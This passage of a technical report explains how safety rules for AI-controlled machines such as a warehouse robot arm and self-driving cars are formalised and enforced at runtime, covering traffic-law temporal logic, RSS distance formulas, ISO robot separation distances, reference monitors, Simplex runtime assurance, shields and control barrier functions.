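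**Proportionate risk.** A monitor can't directly enforce the rule "keep the risk proportionate to the benefit", because no single event breaks it and comparing many runs doesn't settle whether it has been met. Somebody has to decide how many bruises, if any, an extra hundred parcels an hour would justify, and whether it matters that the workers are hurt while the firm benefits. That decision may produce a speed limit, such as 0.25 metres per second, that a monitor can enforce. If the firm later staffs the aisle with trainees, the monitor will keep enforcing the same limit even if the risk is no longer proportionate.

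### A method for sorting requirements

The theory of monitors starts from a precisely stated rule. Koch's April 2026 preprint starts earlier, with objectives like those in ISO/IEC 42001 or the NIST framework, and proposes a way to decide how each should be handled. An objective can stay with the people who set the organisation's aims and exceptions. Engineers can also build part of it into the design, check it at runtime, or leave it to assurance, which covers logs, audits and incident reviews. Several of these methods can apply to one objective, and a person makes ambiguous or high-impact decisions by default.

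Koch provides a six-part rubric for judging how well a requirement suits runtime enforcement:

- **Timing of harm:** must the control prevent the harm, or can people assess it afterwards?
- **Observability:** does the machine have the relevant facts before it acts?
- **Determinacy:** can someone write the requirement as a crisp rule?
- **Judgement:** how much social or ethical judgement does it need?
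- **Reversibility:** how hard is a mistake to undo?
- **Evidence:** can a log show clearly what the control did, and who or what was responsible?

The speed limit does well on all six criteria. Proportionate risk does badly on determinacy and judgement, and equal treatment does badly on observability because the relevant facts lie in other runs. The criteria overlap somewhat. A rule that needs a lot of ethical judgement is nearly always hard to write precisely, so the answers for judgement and determinacy will usually agree.

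The two-second handover shows a more serious gap in the rubric. The requirement scores well on most criteria, yet a halting monitor can't enforce it. No criterion directly tests whether the control can prevent the event that completes a breach. Koch writes about software agents that act through tools, where a check on the tools can stop nearly everything the agent does. For a machine, controllability should probably be a seventh criterion.

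For each control, Koch would have designers fill in seven fields, which the preprint writes as

$$\kappa = \langle a, x, r, \phi, \delta, \epsilon, o \rangle.$$

The table gives the preprint's example, a rule that only approved vendors may receive purchase orders, beside an illustration for the arm.

| Field | Purchase orders | Speed limit for the arm |
|---|---|---|
| $a$, who or what acts | Procurement agent | Motion controller |
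| $x$, type of action | Create a purchase order | Move the arm |
| $r$, protected resource or outside effect | Vendor record | Body of a nearby person |
| $\phi$, condition | Vendor is on the approved list | Speed is at most 0.25 m/s if anyone is within 2.3 m |
| $\delta$, decision | Allow or deny | Allow, or rewrite the command to a lower speed |
| $\epsilon$, evidence | Signed record of the decision | Time, distance, requested speed and permitted speed |
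| $o$, accountable owner | Procurement department | Warehouse safety manager |

The last two fields do the most to connect the control with governance. An engineer could build a working speed limiter without them, but an investigator would struggle to find out why the arm slowed down, and nobody would be responsible for changing the limit.

Koch tries the method on an imaginary procurement agent with five requirements. The vendor rule and a rule that a person must approve purchases above €5,000 suit runtime enforcement, because the software has the vendor's identity and the price before it orders. Limiting the agent to the systems it needs is partly a runtime matter, but restricted login credentials enforce much of this limit in advance. The requirement that supplier rankings be fair, explainable and open to challenge scores low, so Koch assigns it to design, periodic audits and human review.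 Making every action traceable is also partly a runtime matter, since the software must log actions as it runs and people replay the log later.

The case also shows how design can make a runtime rule easier to enforce. If the agent has access only to procurement tools, the vendor check has less to cover. Similarly, a metal stop that limits how far the arm can swing would leave its monitor with less to check.

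The method is untested. The preprint reports no trial on a real system and no check of whether two engineers would sort the same requirement the same way. Koch, an independent researcher and the preprint's only author, describes the preprint as a position paper with a method, and worked from public summaries of the ISO standards, not a detailed reading of their clauses.

### Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act

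Some requirements need checking only once. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) notes that if a policy depends only on the agent itself, a system can evaluate it at deployment or at the start of a task, without intercepting each step. "The arm must have a stop button" is one such rule. Runtime checks are necessary when compliance can change while the machine runs.

Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Governance-as-Code*, come close to sorting the Act's requirements for high-risk systems in this way. They wrote 43 automatic checks, mostly for Articles 9 to 15, and assigned them to three stages: before deployment, when a firm releases a new version, and at runtime. When they tried the checks on an advisory chatbot and a marketing-text generator, they found the same twelve problems as a manual expert audit. Most were missing tests, reviews or records, not forbidden actions that a check had stopped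 in progress.

Neither of those systems moves anything, so their stages don't apply directly to the arm, which the articles cover only indirectly through machinery law. The arm's placements in the table and the reasons for them are the author's own analysis.

| Article | Stage in Paul and Nandy | Placement for the arm | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9, risk management | Before deployment | People and audit | Finding foreseeable risks and deciding which to accept takes judgement |
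| 10, data governance | Before deployment; bias tests at release | Design time | Stopping the arm can't change the data that trained its model |
| 11, technical documentation | Before deployment | People and audit | Someone has to judge whether the description is accurate |
| 12, record-keeping | Runtime | Runtime | The arm can refuse to start a movement unless its logger is working |
| 13, information for users | At release | People and audit | No sensor shows whether a supervisor understood the instructions |
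| 14, human oversight | Runtime | Runtime for the stop button; people for the rest | The button triggers a definite response, but understanding and alertness are states of mind |
| 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | At release | Mostly design time; runtime for fail-safes | Accuracy is a rate over many runs, so tests must measure it before use |

The two classifications differ most on human oversight. Paul and Nandy treat all of Article 14 as enforceable at runtime by dividing a system's actions into three groups. The system pauses for approval before irreversible actions, carries out reversible ones of moderate risk and queues them for review, and leaves the rest to spot checks. A robot arm that makes an irreversible movement every few seconds can't pause for approval each time, so its designers have to settle most of these questions in advance by deciding which movements to allow.

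Article 15 is hard to enforce at runtime for the same reason as the contract about mean response times. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and if the provider declares that 99% of grips will succeed, one dropped parcel doesn't violate that commitment. A monitor therefore has no specific action to block, but it can still stop the arm when the gripper's force sensor fails.

Record-keeping is the only article in the table that can be enforced entirely at runtime, though the machine can ensure only that a record exists, not that anyone reads it. Where some of the other articles belong depends on how broadly one reads them. For example, a lawyer who counts every safeguard that comes out of a risk assessment as part of Article 9 would include the speed limit, which would move part of that article to runtime, but people would still have to do the risk assessment.

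## How does a written rule become a condition that software can check?

The arm's speed limit was easy to classify because it was already a formula, but laws are rarely written that way. Somebody has to find the duty in the text, define its terms as quantities that a sensor can measure, choose thresholds, list exceptions, resolve conflicts with other rules, and test the result against cases that lawyers have judged. In Koch's seven-field description of a control, all of this work defines one field, the condition $\phi$.

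Traffic law is a useful example because legislatures wrote it for human drivers, and self-driving cars have to obey it anyway.

### From a paragraph of law to a formula

In *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (2020), Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues translated a set of German motorway rules into temporal logic. They first collected the legal requirements on each topic from the German Road Traffic Regulation, the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, court decisions, a legal commentary and advice from lawyers. They then restated each rule in precise everyday language, including the situations in which it applies, so that lawyers could check it without reading logic. Finally, they defined the predicates and combined them into a formula.

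Section 4(1) of the Regulation contains two duties. Drivers must normally stay far enough behind the vehicle ahead to stop even if it brakes suddenly, and a driver in front must not brake hard without good reason. The researchers made these into separate rules. Their version of the first requires a car to keep a safe distance from every vehicle ahead in its lane. If another car cuts in and takes away the gap, the car behind has a set time $t_c$ to restore it. In slightly abbreviated form, the formula is

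$$G\big(\text{same lane} \wedge \text{in front} \wedge \neg\, O_{[0,t_c]}(\text{cut-in begins}) \Rightarrow \text{safe distance}\big).$$

$G$ means "at every moment", and $O_{[0,t_c]}$ means "at least once in the last $t_c$ seconds". The formula requires a safe distance from any vehicle ahead in the same lane, unless that vehicle began to cut in within the last $t_c$ seconds. The researchers set $t_c$ to three seconds.

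This is temporal logic, which extends ordinary logic with operators for what holds over time. The researchers used metric temporal logic, which can attach time intervals to those operators. Two years after the motorway work, Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff applied the same method to junctions in *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*. They point out that linear temporal logic, a simpler variety, can express that a car stops before it enters a junction but not how long it stands there.

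Some rules depend on what happens next. For example, a car must not move into the right-hand lane if a vehicle on the access ramp ahead is about to join the motorway. Software that analyses a recording can check later in the recording whether the vehicle joined. A car on the road has to predict whether it will, so a formula that works well for an audit may work less well in runtime enforcement.

### Terms that needed numbers

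"In front of" is easy to define by comparing the positions of two bumpers, but many other terms have no obvious boundary. The table shows how the two papers defined some of them.

| Term in the rule | Condition that the software checks |
|---|---|
| Congestion | At least three vehicles ahead in the lane at 10 km/h or less |
| Only slightly faster than traffic on the left | Less than 20 km/h faster |
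| Abrupt braking on an empty road | Slowing by more than 2 m/s² |
| Driving so slowly that it impedes traffic | At least 54 km/h below the permitted or suggested speed |
| Stopping at a stop sign | Standing still for three seconds within one metre of the line |
| Endangering another car at a junction | Making it brake, arriving less than half a second after it leaves, or being there less than one second before it arrives |

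The researchers cite courts and legal commentary for many of the rules, but they label the numbers "user-defined". Another team could start from the same sources and choose two seconds for the stop sign.

Maierhofer and colleagues explain that traffic law is imprecise partly because courts have to decide cases on poor evidence. A witness can rarely give a car's speed to the nearest kilometre per hour. The researchers argue that precise rules make sense for self-driving cars because these cars record their surroundings. But vague terms also let a single sentence cover dry roads, black ice, and situations that no legislator imagined, and better recordings don't help a precise rule do the same.

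### How far is a sufficient distance?

The following distance depends heavily on the numbers chosen. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) of Mobileye, a company that develops driver-assistance and self-driving technology, proposed a model called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). They began with the duty of care in tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. Drivers could not drive at all if they prepared for the worst that everyone else could do, so they make reasonable assumptions about each other, which RSS states as numbers.

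Suppose a rear car travels at speed $v_r$ behind a front car at speed $v_f$, and the front car suddenly brakes. RSS assumes that the front car decelerates at no more than $b_f$, so it travels at least $v_f^2/(2b_f)$ before it stops.

The rear car needs a response time $\rho$ before it brakes. In the worst case it is accelerating at $a$ throughout that time, so it travels $v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2$ and reaches a speed of $v_r + a\rho$. It then slows by at least $b_r$ and travels up to $(v_r + a\rho)^2/2b_r$ before it stops. The gap has to cover the difference between the two cars' stopping distances:

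$$d_{\min} = \left[\, v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_r} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_f} \,\right]_+$$

The plus sign means that a negative result counts as zero. The formula compares only where the cars stop, and the proof shows that this is enough if $b_r$ is smaller than $b_f$. Once the cars reach the same speed, the gap keeps shrinking until both have stopped, so it is smallest either at the start or at the end.

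Suppose two cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) when the front car brakes at 8 m/s² and stops after 25 metres. The rear car takes 0.5 seconds to respond and accelerates at 2 m/s² during that time, so it travels 10.25 metres and reaches 21 m/s before it brakes. If it then brakes at 4 m/s², it needs another 55.1 metres to stop, so the required gap is 40.4 metres. If it brakes at 6 m/s², it needs only 36.75 metres and the required gap falls to 22 metres.

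The next table adds other choices for the same two cars. The last row uses the values from the German motorway study, whose formula leaves out acceleration during the response time.

| Response time | Rear-car braking | Front-car braking | Required gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 40.4 m |
| 0.5 s | 6 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 22.0 m |
| 0.5 s | 4 m/s² | 10 m/s² | 45.4 m |
| 0.5 s | 4 m/s² | Unlimited | 65.4 m |
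| 0.3 s | 10 m/s² | 10.5 m/s² | 7.0 m |

Every row is a precise version of the same duty to keep a sufficient distance. Section 4(1) doesn't specify whether the rear car brakes at 4 or 6 m/s², so an engineer who chooses between them decides what "sufficient" means. Measuring the car's brakes doesn't settle the choice, because $b_r$ is the braking that the designers commit the car to, and a car with good brakes could manage both. The higher value allows shorter gaps but makes stops harsher, and the car may not achieve it on a wet road.

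Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge this problem. A high value for $b_f$ makes the assumptions safer but the driving more defensive. If $b_f$ is unlimited, the car treats every vehicle ahead as if it were standing still, which would prevent normal traffic flow. They argue that regulators should set the values.

Regulators have set a few of these assumptions. Slides from IEEE (2022), an engineering association that writes technical standards, give two examples. German rules for autonomous vehicles allow the assumption that vehicles ahead brake at no more than 10 m/s². A United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping treats braking harder than 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre. According to the slides, published in January 2022, these were the only such assumptions in regulation at the time. The German figure would set $b_f$, but the engineer would still have to choose $b_r$.

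Maierhofer and colleagues object that RSS has no legal basis because it doesn't derive from national law. The inventors of RSS would reply that it interprets the duty of care, which is law. The objection is fair for the numbers in RSS, but it applies equally to the user-defined numbers in the German studies.

### What IEEE 2846 leaves open

IEEE published a standard for these assumptions, IEEE 2846, in April 2022. It lists what developers must assume about other road users in a set of common driving situations. For example, when a car follows another vehicle, developers must assume an upper limit on how hard that vehicle might brake. The slides, which describe the draft standard, write this as $\beta(t) \le \beta_{\max}$ and give no value for $\beta_{\max}$. According to the slides, the methods for checking a model also include no specific pass or fail criteria.

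The assumptions have to cover behaviour that is "reasonably foreseeable", which the draft defines as technically possible and with a "credible or measurable rate of occurrence". That definition is still vague, because somebody has to decide what is credible. In a literature review that accompanies the standard, pedestrian speeds range from an average of 1.5 m/s at a crosswalk to a maximum of 12.4 m/s for running. If developers assume the maximum, the car has to allow for everyone on the pavement moving at that speed, but if they assume the average, it could fail to allow for a jogger.

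IEEE (2024) followed up with a recommended practice, IEEE 3321, on how to find and validate values for the assumptions. The working group responsible for both documents cautions on its *WG* page that following them does not guarantee the safety of the whole system. Errors in perception and prediction are outside the scope of IEEE 2846. The main contribution of IEEE 2846 is probably to divide the question "how careful is careful enough?" into named quantities, so that a regulator can ask a manufacturer which value it chose for each one and why.

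### The protective distance for the arm

Engineers who install robot arms get more help with the numbers. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that share a workspace with people, gives a formula for how far a person must be from a moving robot. As Bricher and Müller (2025), in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework*, present it, the distance is

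$$S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r.$$

$S_h$ is how far the person walks before the robot stops. $S_r$ is how far the robot moves before it reacts, and $S_s$ is how far it moves while stopping. $C$ is how far a hand can reach past the edge of the monitored zone before the sensor registers it, and the two $Z$ terms are the uncertainties in the person's and the robot's positions.

Suppose a person walks towards the warehouse arm at 1.6 m/s while the arm moves towards the person at 1.0 m/s. The arm takes 0.1 seconds to react and 0.3 seconds to stop, and the margins $C$, $Z_d$ and $Z_r$ add up to 0.2 metres. If the arm slows steadily, its average speed while stopping is half its initial speed, a simplification that *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance between a Human and a Robot* also appears to use. Then

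$$S_p = \underbrace{1.6 \times 0.4}_{0.64} + \underbrace{1.0 \times 0.1}_{0.10} + \underbrace{\tfrac{1}{2} \times 1.0 \times 0.3}_{0.15} + 0.2 = 1.09\ \text{m}.$$

The software can now check a predicate, "the person is at least 1.09 metres away", and stop the arm when it becomes false.

The specification supplies the most debatable assumption, the person's speed. If no sensor measures it, engineers must assume 1.6 m/s, or 2.0 m/s when the person is within half a metre. They can measure the reaction and stopping times on the arm itself. Two firms that install the same arm with the same sensors should therefore calculate similar distances, whereas two car makers could apply the RSS formula correctly and get distances that differ by a factor of two.

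*Robotics — Safety requirements* (ISO 10218-2:2025), the current standard for industrial robot installations, incorporates most of the specification's requirements. It covers separation distance in a mandatory annex.

People can move faster than the assumed 1.6 m/s. If someone jogs towards the arm at 4 m/s, $S_h$ grows from 0.64 to 1.6 metres and the required distance rises to 2.05 metres. This assumption is more plausible because the standard covers only workplaces where public access is excluded or restricted and the people near the robot are working adults. An engineer who put the same arm in a shop would need a different basis for the assumed speed.

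Changing the machine also changes the required distance. If the firm replaced the scanner with a camera system that took 0.3 seconds to react, the distance would grow by $0.2 \times (1.6 + 1.0) = 0.52$ metres. Bricher and Müller tested a camera system that used deep learning to adjust a robot's speed according to how far away detected people or body parts were. It shortened the work cycle by up to 15% compared with conventional safety technology, though they stress that it is not a certified safety system.

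### Lawful exceptions

Drivers sometimes have good reason to break a traffic rule. A solid line tells them to stay in their lane, but a driver may cross it to avoid a crash if there is no safer way out. Without the exception, an engineer needs only the predicate "the car crosses a solid line". With it, the rule might become

$$G\big(\text{crosses line} \Rightarrow \text{crash imminent} \wedge \neg\,\text{can stop in time} \wedge \text{other lane clear}\big).$$

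Each new predicate needs its own thresholds. The engineer has to decide how likely a crash must be to count as imminent, how hard the car must be able to brake before stopping counts as an option, and how much of the other lane has to be clear.

Exceptions are manageable when the law lists them. The German motorway rules forbid overtaking on the right, and Maierhofer and colleagues include exceptions for slow queues on the left, lanes separated by a broad marking, and access ramps. Other exceptions are harder to list. Their junction rules leave out signals from police officers, so a car that an officer waves through a red light violates the formula. The rules also leave out pedestrians and cyclists, and they assume the car has an unobstructed view.

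A missing exception does much less damage in an audit than in runtime enforcement. If software flags the car that followed the officer's signal, an auditor can hear the explanation and dismiss the violation. But if a monitor stops a car from crossing a solid line to avoid a fallen motorcyclist, an explanation afterward can't undo the harm. This is a reason to let monitors block only actions that are almost never justified and log other apparent violations for people to review.

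### Rules that conflict

Exceptions often settle conflicts between rules. Section 4(1) restricts hard braking, but it also requires drivers to keep their distance, which may require braking hard. Maierhofer and colleagues resolve this by counting abrupt braking behind another vehicle as unnecessary only if the car still has a safe distance, so the distance rule takes priority once the gap is too small.

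Another method is to rank the rules. *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules* (2021) describes earlier work that sets priorities to handle exceptions and conflicts in the overtaking rules of Queensland, Australia. A ranking could place "avoid collisions" above "do not cross solid lines", so that a car breaks the less important rule when it can't obey both. But a strict ranking doesn't account for how badly each rule is broken. If "keep a safe following distance" ranks above "do not cross solid lines", a car might cross a solid line to regain ten centimetres of following distance.

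*Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification* (2022) proposes turning each traffic rule into a timed automaton, a model with a set of states and clocks that control when it can move between them. Before a car is on the road, engineers could run several of these models in parallel to look for situations in which the rules conflict.

Designers can also write rules that can't conflict. In the basic version of RSS, each vehicle ahead places an upper limit on how much the car may accelerate, and a negative limit means the car must brake. The car can satisfy all the limits by obeying the lowest. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that this approach would fail if RSS also required a car to speed up when another approached fast from behind, because the car might then have to accelerate for the vehicle behind and brake for the one in front.

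If every rule for the warehouse arm only sets a maximum speed, the arm can always comply by standing still. If the firm adds a rule that the arm must move away from anyone who approaches, compliance can become impossible when two workers approach from opposite sides.

### Testing the formulas

Maierhofer and colleagues checked recordings of more than 2,500 vehicles against their motorway formulas. Of these vehicles, 62.92% always kept a safe distance, 77.92% kept to the speed limits and 94.93% avoided unnecessary braking, but only 36.56% obeyed every rule tested. Very few vehicles broke more than one rule, because the failure rates for the individual rules add up to barely more than the 63.44% of vehicles that broke at least one.

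Every recorded vehicle complied with three of the rules, including those against reversing and against blocking the emergency lane, because none attempted a violation or was in a position to show one. In logic, "if there is congestion, leave an emergency lane" counts as satisfied when there is no congestion. This also inflates the compliance rate for stop signs at junctions. About 90% of vehicles complied, but most of them never passed a stop sign, so the rate among those that did must have been lower. Most of the violators rolled slowly over the line, and some stopped on or just beyond it. In a separate simulation of junctions with traffic lights, about 18% of vehicles broke the traffic-light rule, mostly by stopping slightly too late.

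These scores may mean that many drivers break the law, or that the formulas are stricter than the law. How strict the distance rule was depended on the situation. It required only 7 metres between two cars at 20 m/s, but 48 metres between a car at 36 m/s and a lorry ahead of it at 24 m/s. A driver who pulled out slightly late to overtake the lorry would fail the rule, and a court might or might not treat that as an offence.

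Decided court cases could help separate the two explanations. Researchers would reconstruct the vehicles' movements in each case, run the formula on them, and compare its result with the court's. Maierhofer and colleagues used court decisions to write their rules, but neither paper reports testing the finished formulas on the facts of decided cases. They also built junction scenarios by hand, including one in which a car fails to give way, and the software flagged the violation. This shows that the formula matches the researchers' reading of the law, which a court might not share. Testing on real cases would be difficult because a judgment rarely records where each car was at every moment.

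Tests also catch mistakes in the logic. The motorway paper's printed definition of unnecessary braking has an "if … then" where it needs an "and". Read literally, it classes every car that isn't braking as braking unnecessarily. Nearly 95% of vehicles passed, so the software can't have worked that way, and the mistake is probably in the printed formula. A lawyer who checked only the everyday wording of the rule would have missed it.

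### Translation by language models

Writing these formulas by hand is slow, so researchers increasingly use large language models. *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (2026) describes them as the most common way to translate everyday language into temporal logic and reports that they outperform earlier neural translators on shared benchmarks. Many older tools accepted only a restricted form of English, or matched each sentence to a known pattern and filled in the blanks.

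Translating legal text into formal logic is a more specialised task. The review *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement* (2025) describes TR2MTL, a system that translates traffic rules from the German Regulation and the Vienna Convention into metric temporal logic. Its best version, which used GPT-4 with worked examples and instructions to reason step by step, was 72.91% accurate. The system dates from 2024 and GPT-4 is now several generations old, so this figure is a poor guide to what current models can do.

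Errors in translating rules into formulas add up quickly. If each translation has a 73% chance of being right and the errors are independent, the chance that ten rules are all correct is about 4%. Somebody would have to check every formula, because a wrong one can look as plausible as a right one. *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (2026) translates traffic rules into Prolog, a logic programming language, in four stages. This could make checking easier if a lawyer can read what each stage produces.

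The 2025 review describes designs that use a language model instead of a formula. The model receives the planned action, the relevant rules and the current situation, then adjusts the action to comply. It might correctly give a police officer's signal priority over a red light, even if no engineer had listed that exception. But there would be no fixed predicate for a lawyer to approve or an engineer to test in advance, and the model might treat two similar situations differently.

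Better models should make fewer translation errors, but even a perfect translation of section 4(1) would need a value for the rear car's braking that the law doesn't give. A language model could generate a value, such as 4 or 6 m/s², with reasons, but a regulator or manufacturer would still have to adopt it and take responsibility for it.

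## How can a system block an unsafe command before the machine moves?

Once somebody has chosen the numbers in a rule, the machine needs a check that applies them to every command before the motors respond. The basic requirements for such a check come from computer security. In the early 1970s, the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and it asked a panel of specialists how to stop programs from accessing files their users weren't allowed to read.

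### Three conditions for the check

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) recommends building systems around a reference monitor, a component that compares attempts to use a file, program or device with a list of what the user may do. It must check every attempt, be tamper-proof, and be small enough to analyse and test completely.

The warehouse arm meets the condition about checking every attempt only if no command can reach the motors without passing through the check. A technician's handheld controller, for example, might have its own connection to the motor drives. Anderson allows a program to skip the check only if it meets the other two conditions itself, because it then becomes part of the security mechanism. The same would apply to the handheld controller.

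Protection against tampering means the arm's planning software can't change the speed limit, and neither can an intruder on the warehouse network or a shift manager who wants more parcels per hour. A limit stored in a file that the planning software can edit is not protected.

The size condition rules out some attractive designs. An engineer can list and test every state of a simple relay circuit, but not of a neural network that recognises people in camera images, so a check that relies on such a network is only as trustworthy as the network.

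Anderson describes a security failure in a Honeywell computer. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but when a program needed to read or write data, it called the operating system, which mostly ran with that confinement switched off. This left the checking to the operating system, which had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, too many to verify, and which testers had broken into several times. A robot has a similar weakness if its maintenance mode suspends its speed limit.

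A robot's wires break and its sensors get dirty, so engineers can't assume, as the panel did, that the hardware works properly. The check also has to handle its own faults.

### Interlocks

The simplest mechanism is an interlock, which prevents two conditions from occurring together. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a lift that can't move with its doors open or open its doors while moving.

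Suppose the warehouse puts a fence around the arm, with a gate for workers. A switch on the gate completes a circuit only when the gate is shut, and the current in that circuit holds a relay closed. When a worker opens the gate, the current stops and a spring opens the relay. This cuts power to the motors and to the electromagnets that hold the brakes off, so the brakes close. A broken wire also stops the current, so it halts the arm instead of disabling the protection.

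This circuit can satisfy all three of Anderson's conditions. It sits on the motors' only power supply, no software can change it, and an engineer can test it completely in an afternoon. But it responds only to whether the gate is open. It would stop the arm even if the worker opening the gate were six metres from it, and it wouldn't detect a worker who is still inside after a colleague shuts the gate. It also can't stop the arm instantly. An arm moving at 1.5 metres per second and slowing at 3 metres per second squared needs half a second and 37.5 centimetres to stop, so the fence has to stand far enough back.

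### Runtime assurance

An interlock on a gate treats a slow arm and a fast one alike. Runtime assurance takes the machine's speed and position into account. In this design, a simple, verified controller takes over when a complex, unverified one nears a safety limit. (Hobbs and colleagues use the term more broadly, for any mechanism that alters unsafe commands while a machine runs.)

The best-known version is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues proposed in 1994 to test new, complex controllers on safety-critical systems (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2026, *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*). A monitor decides whether the complex controller or a backup controls the motors. On the warehouse arm, the complex controller would be the trained model with its motion software, and the backup would be a short program that brakes the arm to a stop.

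As with the speed limit near people, the monitor has to act before the arm breaks the rule. It therefore keeps the arm in a safe set, the states from which the backup can still prevent a violation. Suppose the arm must stay at least one metre from a worker who is standing still. If the arm is at distance $d$, approaches at speed $v$ and can slow at $b$, it is in the safe set when

$$\frac{v^2}{2b} \le d - 1.$$

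The left side is the distance the arm needs to stop, and the right side is the distance it has left.

Suppose the arm is 1.5 metres away and approaching at 1.5 metres per second, with $b = 3$ metres per second squared. It has 0.5 metres left before the limit and needs 0.375 metres to stop, so it is still in the safe set. The model commands it to continue at the same speed. The monitor runs ten times a second, so it predicts the arm's state 0.1 seconds later. The arm would then have only 0.35 metres left, which is too little to stop in, so the monitor rejects the command and the backup brakes at once, stopping the arm 12.5 centimetres short of the limit. If the monitor had checked only the arm's present state, it would have accepted the command, and the arm would have overrun the limit by 2.5 centimetres.

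This reasoning doesn't depend on how the model chose its command. The firm could replace the model every month without reverifying the monitor and the backup, as long as the arm's brakes, sensors and surroundings stayed the same. This makes runtime assurance attractive for AI, because engineers can rarely verify a large neural network. Hobbs and colleagues caution that engineers still need some confidence in the main controller.

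Engineers can calculate the safe set in advance, as in the formula above, but this becomes very hard for machines with many moving parts. Alternatively, the monitor can simulate the backup's manoeuvre from the machine's predicted state each time and check whether it ends safely. Simulation adapts better to changing surroundings, but small errors grow over a long manoeuvre.

Designers also have to decide when to return control to the main controller. It could resume as soon as the danger has passed, but then the machine might switch back and forth rapidly at the boundary. A latched design waits for a separate release condition, such as a worker's approval. On a busy shift, however, a worker might repeatedly press "resume" without looking.

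ASTM F3269, a standard for unmanned aircraft, is based on the Simplex architecture. It covers designs with several backup controllers, for example one to avoid other aircraft, one to avoid the ground and one to stay out of no-fly zones. Two of these dangers can arise together, and Hobbs and colleagues say how best to combine the backups is still a research question. One design deals with the most critical danger first, so an aircraft might enter forbidden airspace to avoid hitting the ground. A second version of the standard allows mechanisms other than switching between controllers.

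### Shields for learned controllers

Braking is a good backup when the only question is how soon to stop. Other rules depend on a sequence of choices, and a choice that looks harmless now can make a later violation unavoidable. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) addresses this problem for reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error from rewards. Its shield keeps the software from carrying out unsafe choices both while it learns and afterwards.

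One example is a 100-litre hot-water tank. The software learns when to open the inlet valve to keep the heater's energy use low. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and to limit wear, the valve must stay in each new position for at least three seconds. Each second, up to 2 litres flow in while the valve is open, and between 0 and 1 litre flows out.

If the software opens the valve when the tank holds 95 litres, the tank could overflow before the valve can close. The valve has to stay open for three seconds, during which 6 litres may flow in and none may flow out. At 93 litres, the level would reach at most 99, so the shield blocks the software from opening the valve above 93 litres. A similar calculation sets the lower limit. The tank can lose 3 litres while the valve is shut, so once the shield has opened the valve because the water is low, it keeps the valve open until the level reaches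 4 litres.

An algorithm can work out these limits. Engineers give it the rule, written in temporal logic, the formal language that the traffic-law researchers used, and a rough model of how the surroundings can behave. The algorithm treats the problem as a game in which the surroundings make the worst move for the controller that the model allows, and the controller responds. It finds every state from which the controller can avoid a violation forever, and the shield permits only actions that are sure to keep the system in those states. The game for the tank has 602 states, and the computer solves it before the system starts running.

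Engineers can place the shield before or after the learning software. A shield placed before the software gives it a list of safe actions to choose from. A shield placed after the software lets safe choices through and replaces unsafe ones, and it also works with a controller that has already finished learning. But software trained this way may never learn to avoid unsafe choices, because the shield always corrects them. Alshiekh and colleagues conclude that the shield has to stay in place after training.

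The paper proves that its shields enforce the rule and forbid an action only if it could lead to a violation under the model. Both results depend on the model of the surroundings. If someone later installs a pump that delivers 3 litres per second, opening the valve at 93 litres could raise the level to 102, and the shield would allow it.

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a tool that generates the model automatically. The demonstrations use small simulated grid worlds, where an agent has to reach a goal without slipping into lava or letting an adversary catch it. The tool can build a complete model of a grid world because a program already defines everything that can happen there. No such program exists for a warehouse, so someone would have to decide what the workers there might do.

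### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function is a formula that limits a machine's commands more tightly as the machine nears a boundary. It works with continuous quantities such as speed, whereas Simplex switches between two controllers and a shield picks from a list of actions.

Suppose again that the arm must stay at least 1.0 metre from a person. Let $h = d - 1.0$ be the distance to spare, which is positive while the arm complies. The control barrier function requires that

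$$\dot h \ge -\gamma h,$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes and $\gamma$ is a gain that the engineer chooses. If the arm obeys this condition, the spare distance can shrink, but only ever more slowly, so it never falls below zero.

With a current distance of 1.5 metres and a gain of 2 per second, $h$ is 0.5 metres and the distance may shrink by at most $2 \times 0.5 = 1.0$ metre per second. If the person is standing still, the arm may approach at up to that speed. The filter leaves the command unchanged if the model outputs 0.6 metres per second, but lowers an output of 1.4 to 1.0, the closest value that satisfies the condition. When an arm has several joints, the filter solves a small optimisation problem in every control cycle to find the permitted command closest to the requested one.

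The limit applies to the speed at which the arm and the person approach each other, so the arm's allowed speed depends on how fast the person is moving. If the person walks towards the arm at 1.6 metres per second, the arm can move towards the person at no more than the limit minus 1.6 metres per second.

| Distance | Fastest permitted approach | What the arm must do if the person walks towards it at 1.6 m/s |
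|---|---|---|
| 2.0 m | 2.0 m/s | Approach at no more than 0.4 m/s |
| 1.8 m | 1.6 m/s | Stand still or retreat |
| 1.5 m | 1.0 m/s | Retreat at 0.6 m/s or faster |
| 1.25 m | 0.5 m/s | Retreat at 1.1 m/s or faster |
| 1.0 m | 0 m/s | Retreat at 1.6 m/s or faster |

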